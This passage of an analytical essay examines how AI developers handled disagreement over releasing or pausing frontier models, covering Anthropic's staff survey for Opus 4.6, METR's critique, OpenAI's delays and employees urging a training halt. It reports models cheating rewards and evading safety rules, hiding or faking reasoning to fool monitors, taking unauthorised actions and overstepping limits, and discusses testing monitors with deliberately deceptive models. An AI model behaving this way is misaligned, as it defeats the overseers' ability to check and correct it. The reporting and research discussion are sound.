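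Testing AI during a pause would end the disagreement only if both sides accepted the test. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that their participants read the same question differently depending on what they expected of AI. Asked to suppose that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person would imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic would assume that some trivial incident had met the definition. Reviewers could likewise each take a middling test result as confirming their own view.

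The executive can guard against this by having opponents say in advance what would change their minds, which is the best part of the adversarial collaboration. Before the pause starts, the epidemiologist would write down how many volunteers would have to fail for her to accept the release, and her colleagues would write down how many would have to succeed for them to oppose it. If no plausible result would change the decision, the executive has no reason to wait for the test, as with the inquiry into panel A.

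She should also choose a condition for ending the pause that somebody can meet on a known date, such as the end of the trial and a written ruling on its results. The pause may still last longer than planned, as the flu researchers' 60-day pause did. The most common reason would probably be an unclear result, so she should decide before the trial begins whether that would lead to a second trial, a limited release, or no release at all.

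## How AI developers have handled disagreement about their own models

In February 2026, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.6, its tests couldn't show whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold was then the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of sixteen staff. Five of them at first gave answers suggesting that the model was at or near the threshold, and Anthropic released it anyway.

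### Sixteen colleagues and one question

Anthropic said in the system card for Opus 4.6 that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests no longer provided useful evidence. In one test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of supporting software, more than twice what it managed with the usual set. Anthropic took this as a sign that better supporting software might bring out abilities the model already had.

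Anthropic surveyed only heavy users about Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it also surveyed other people, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, although it recognised that people with little experience of a model are poor judges of it. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own field after three months of improvements to the surrounding software.

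Of the sixteen respondents, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with a person's help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had lowered their opinion of the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the sixteen believed the model could do the job.

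Anthropic was sensible to follow up, since some of the five might have misunderstood the question, but it spoke only to those five, whose answers implied more risk. If all five had misread the question or answered hastily, some of the other eleven probably had too, and a few of those might have become more worried on reflection. If three of the sixteen really thought the model could do the job, and each respondent had a one in five chance of ticking the wrong box, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of the three ticked "unlikely" and was never asked to reconsider.

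The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, on a case that Anthropic called "more tenuous than for any previous model". Their decision affected the model's safeguards less than one might expect, because crossing the threshold would have required security measures that Opus 4.6 already had and a report arguing that Anthropic had identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on close calls. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the release. If the two had instead agreed with the five worried answers, Anthropic would presumably have had to finish the report first, which might have delayed the release by a few days.

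A developer that already meets the requirements of the next threshold doesn't need its experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Meeting the requirements early is fairly easy when the main one is a document. It would be much harder at Anthropic's following threshold for automated research, which required security strong enough to keep a foreign government from stealing the model.

### What METR found in the survey

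Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of its models published later in February, rates the danger from automated research "very low" and describes Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate all the work that research in important fields requires. That is a higher bar than an entry-level job, but the main evidence was the same survey. METR reviewed this part of the assessment with access to the survey's questions and other unpublished material.

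METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several flaws in Anthropic's survey of sixteen of its staff. The lowest available answer to the central question was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought the idea absurd. If all sixteen had seen a 30% chance that the model would meet the threshold within three months, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought it would. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

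A 50% cut-off shows whether staff think a model is more likely than not to meet the threshold, but ruling that out requires much more confidence. In Anthropic's favour, the question allowed for three months of improvements, so a worried respondent could say yes about a model that wasn't yet able to do the job.

The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the title, told staff in the first line that the results would help rule that level in or out, and asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might have nudged people toward saying the model was less capable. It also worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

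Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the central question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person with the others because their original answer was clearly about something else. METR's original review, which METR (2026) summarises, treated this as a significant flaw. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one hadn't answered. METR dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its text.

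METR also disputed whether the survey's question was the right one. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, AI research could speed up enormously before any model fully replaced a researcher. Even sixteen honest and confident answers of "no" would not have ruled out such a speedup.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating much of any dangerous field of research. An executive who asked METR only whether the risk was acceptable would not have learned that it found the evidence inadequate.

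In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi judged the release correct but said the process was "breaking down", and he doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. He also thought every other developer's system was worse.

METR began its official review on March 6 and published it on May 8, about three months after the model's release, so even a negative verdict couldn't have prevented it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it didn't do so and removed nothing. METR hopes to limit future publication checks to sensitive details. But when a developer can suppress an outside reviewer's objections, the public has little reason to take the reviewer's silence as agreement.

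### Evidence that only a release could produce

If Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 back until METR was satisfied with the case for its safety, METR would have lacked some of the evidence that could satisfy it, namely months of public use.

How much this matters depends on how informative the lack of public reports was. Suppose an outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate a dangerous field of research, and that if it could, there was an 80% chance somebody would credibly report it within three months. Three months without a report should lower the 10% estimate to about 2%. But a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. If the chance of a report was only 30%, three months without one should lower the estimate only to about 7%.

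Some of the evidence didn't depend on a release. METR could have tested an unreleased model if Anthropic had given it access. Automated AI research would also probably appear first inside an AI company, and Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily. Holding back the public release would not have reduced that danger, and Anthropic could still have watched its own research for signs of a sudden speedup. The evidence lost in a pause would mainly have been about what the model could do in other fields and when other people used it.

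Releasing a model to find out whether it is dangerous is a poor way to protect the public. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate dangerous research, the evidence might have been an accident or an attack. METR's reasoning was sound in May, but it couldn't have justified the decision to release the model in February, just as a safe landing didn't prove NASA right about *Discovery*.

If the experts would be satisfied only by evidence from months of ordinary use, a pause that lasts until they agree can't end, because it prevents that use. A limited release to vetted customers, like the one in the statistician's case, would provide part of that evidence.

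### Later models and later surveys

Anthropic kept surveying its staff for its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, the company also gave examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, tracked how fast its models' overall test scores were rising, and reported outside testing. These additions fit METR's request for evidence that would give earlier warning than a survey.

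According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic again judged that the threshold for automated research had not been met, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Opus 4.6, a less capable model, had at first drawn five worried answers, so the count probably depends on who answers and how the question is worded as well as on the model.

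The test scores were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the method. Anthropic attributed the speedup to discoveries its researchers made with little help from AI. Experts could agree on the speedup but disagree about its cause, which outsiders can hardly check because they can't see who had which idea.

An author at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research still thinks asking staff is one of the best ways to find out how much AI speeds up research. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author estimates that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question would put the speedup closer to 1.5 times than four. If so, careful questioning could produce a very different answer from quick questioning. In the Opus 4.6 survey, individual estimates of productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

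Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. *Overview*, another summary of the card, notes that the company's safety policy didn't require the restriction. So the doubt about automated research again had no effect on who could use the model.

By August, Anthropic had become more worried about a different danger, that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. Its August 14 Risk Report raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the Risk Report but hadn't. METR had found a miscounted answer in the previous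 report, which suggests that the Trust should have requested one.

### Precautions for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic compared its caution over Opus 4.6 with its treatment of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It had neither ruled out nor established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, a threshold much like the one in the invented case. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them and tighter protection against theft.

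Anthropic's main reason was that Opus 4 had more knowledge of such weapons than earlier models, so the company could no longer clear it as confidently. The company described its own uncertainty and didn't report disagreement among its experts.

Experts can be uncertain without disagreeing. If ten reviewers each think there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold, they agree completely, so a rule that stops work only when experts disagree would let work on it continue. Anthropic's precaution for Opus 4 would have covered both uncertainty and disagreement, because it depended on whether the company could rule out the danger and not on how many people objected.

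But Anthropic didn't pause. It had the safeguards ready and released the model with them. If they hadn't been ready, the same doubt would have forced it to choose between holding back a model that might be harmless and releasing one that might be dangerous.

### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its experts' assessments contributed to that finding, but OpenAI didn't say whether they disagreed with one another or were all equally unsure.

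The Hugging Face break-in had also worried people. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem seemed more widespread than researchers had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). His account is second-hand, and it concerns whether OpenAI could contain its models, not whether Astra was skilled enough at cyberattacks to count as Critical.

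Further testing confirmed the worse possibility. OpenAI then announced that it would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest cyberattack abilities initially reserved for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So the delay ended because OpenAI knew which safeguards the model needed and had decided that it could provide them, not because it had shown the model to be harmless.

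That August, Anthropic instead said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios. Within weeks, however, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses followed actual misbehaviour, so Anthropic didn't have to settle a dispute about what the models might do.

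OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits on what it was authorised to do, according to a September Reuters report on a *Wall Street Journal* article. Experts can agree that a model overstepped its limits while disagreeing about how often it may do so before it becomes too dangerous to release.

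None of these companies reported stopping because its experts disagreed. Anthropic did disclose two such disagreements, over Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but neither led it to treat the research threshold as crossed. Unpublished disagreement may have contributed to some of the delays, particularly Astra's. An executive can justify stopping to customers and investors much more easily by citing a failed test than by citing four colleagues' doubts, so developers that stop have a reason to attribute the decision to a test.

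### Staff who want training stopped

The most serious dispute so far concerns unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Researchers hadn't found technical ways to control those models. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had already described elite researchers leading a revolt at their companies in October.

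Mills's sources had two main technical worries. The first was that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. The second was that monitoring may miss dangerous plans. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning before they act so that a monitor can check it, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version that will satisfy the monitor.

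Outsiders can't tell how many employees hold each view. The figure of more than two dozen is the number of sources, not objectors, and people who want to stop may be more willing to talk to a journalist than colleagues who are content. The business publication Inc. Russia points out that nobody outside can assess the danger independently while the models' details remain secret. However, the employees are among the very few people with both the expertise and the access to judge these models. Many presumably own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet even if they would be anonymous.

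Later coverage sometimes simplified the dispute. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes researchers and executives as divided over whether to continue. Mills describes insiders as divided over whether the problem is fixable, and says some employees separately fear that executives will put profit before safety. Better evidence might settle whether the problem is fixable, but it would do little to ease the fear about executives, because employees who distrust them will also doubt that they would act on the evidence. An independent judge with the power to hold a release would do more to ease that fear.

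People who object to releasing these models and people who object to training them are also responding to different hazards. Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from using it to build weapons or attack computers, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping its operators' control or sabotaging their work. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If staff mainly fear losing control of the models, a pause on release alone won't meet their objection. It would still lose the company customers, and it would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies.

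### Replies, and a test both sides might accept

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

Those replies are about willingness, but the employees who want training stopped claim that nobody knows how to control a model much smarter than the people testing it. Neither company told Mills why it thinks they are wrong, though either may have answered the employees in private. Under a procedure like the NRC's, the objectors would have a written answer. Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Senator Brian Schatz called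 it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year.

The two camps might agree on a pause even though they disagree about what it would show. Suppose a company stopped training more capable models until its monitors could reliably catch deception in the ones it already had. Employees who think the problem is fixable should expect to lose little, because the pause would be short. Those who think it isn't fixable should expect a long pause, which is what they want.

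The test would have to be one that the models couldn't cheat, and the sceptics' main worry is that they could. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If a model can deceive its monitors, a report of no deception may mean either that there was none or that the model hid it too well. Anthropic had already met a mild version of this problem when it used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested Opus 4.6. It acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to distort its own results, though it found no sign of this.

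Researchers could get around part of the difficulty by deliberately training some models to deceive and checking whether a separate team catches them. Since they would know which models were deceptive, they could count how many the team missed. If it missed many, even optimists should agree that the monitors weren't ready. If it caught nearly all of them, sceptics could still object that a smarter model would deceive in ways nobody had thought to plant. The company would need to decide beforehand how much weight to give that objection.

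### A limit for every company

A company that stops alone also has to worry about rivals that don't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the leading developers agree on common limits. According to Inc. Russia, they would set in advance a level of ability beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees. Mills reported that Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September, the head of alignment at Anthropic had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The companies have made no binding agreement.

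Common limits would remove much of a company's reason to continue despite a warning, because it would know that its competitors also had to pause at the limit. Such limits would also address an objection from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company.

It is hard to measure whether a model has reached a limit set in advance. When Opus 4.6 came near the limit Anthropic had set for it, the tests stopped being informative, sixteen employees gave conflicting answers, and METR doubted that the limit was in the right place. Arguments among several companies would be worse, since each would gain from deciding that its own model was just below the limit and a rival's just above it. A limit on computing power, like the one in the treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers, would be far easier to check,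 though computing power is a crude guide to danger.

The agreement would also have to say what a company must do when it can't tell whether it has reached the limit. OpenAI slowed Astra's release while it was unsure, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in what it called a "gray zone". If two companies under the same agreement followed those examples, one could slow a release and the other go ahead with the same test results.
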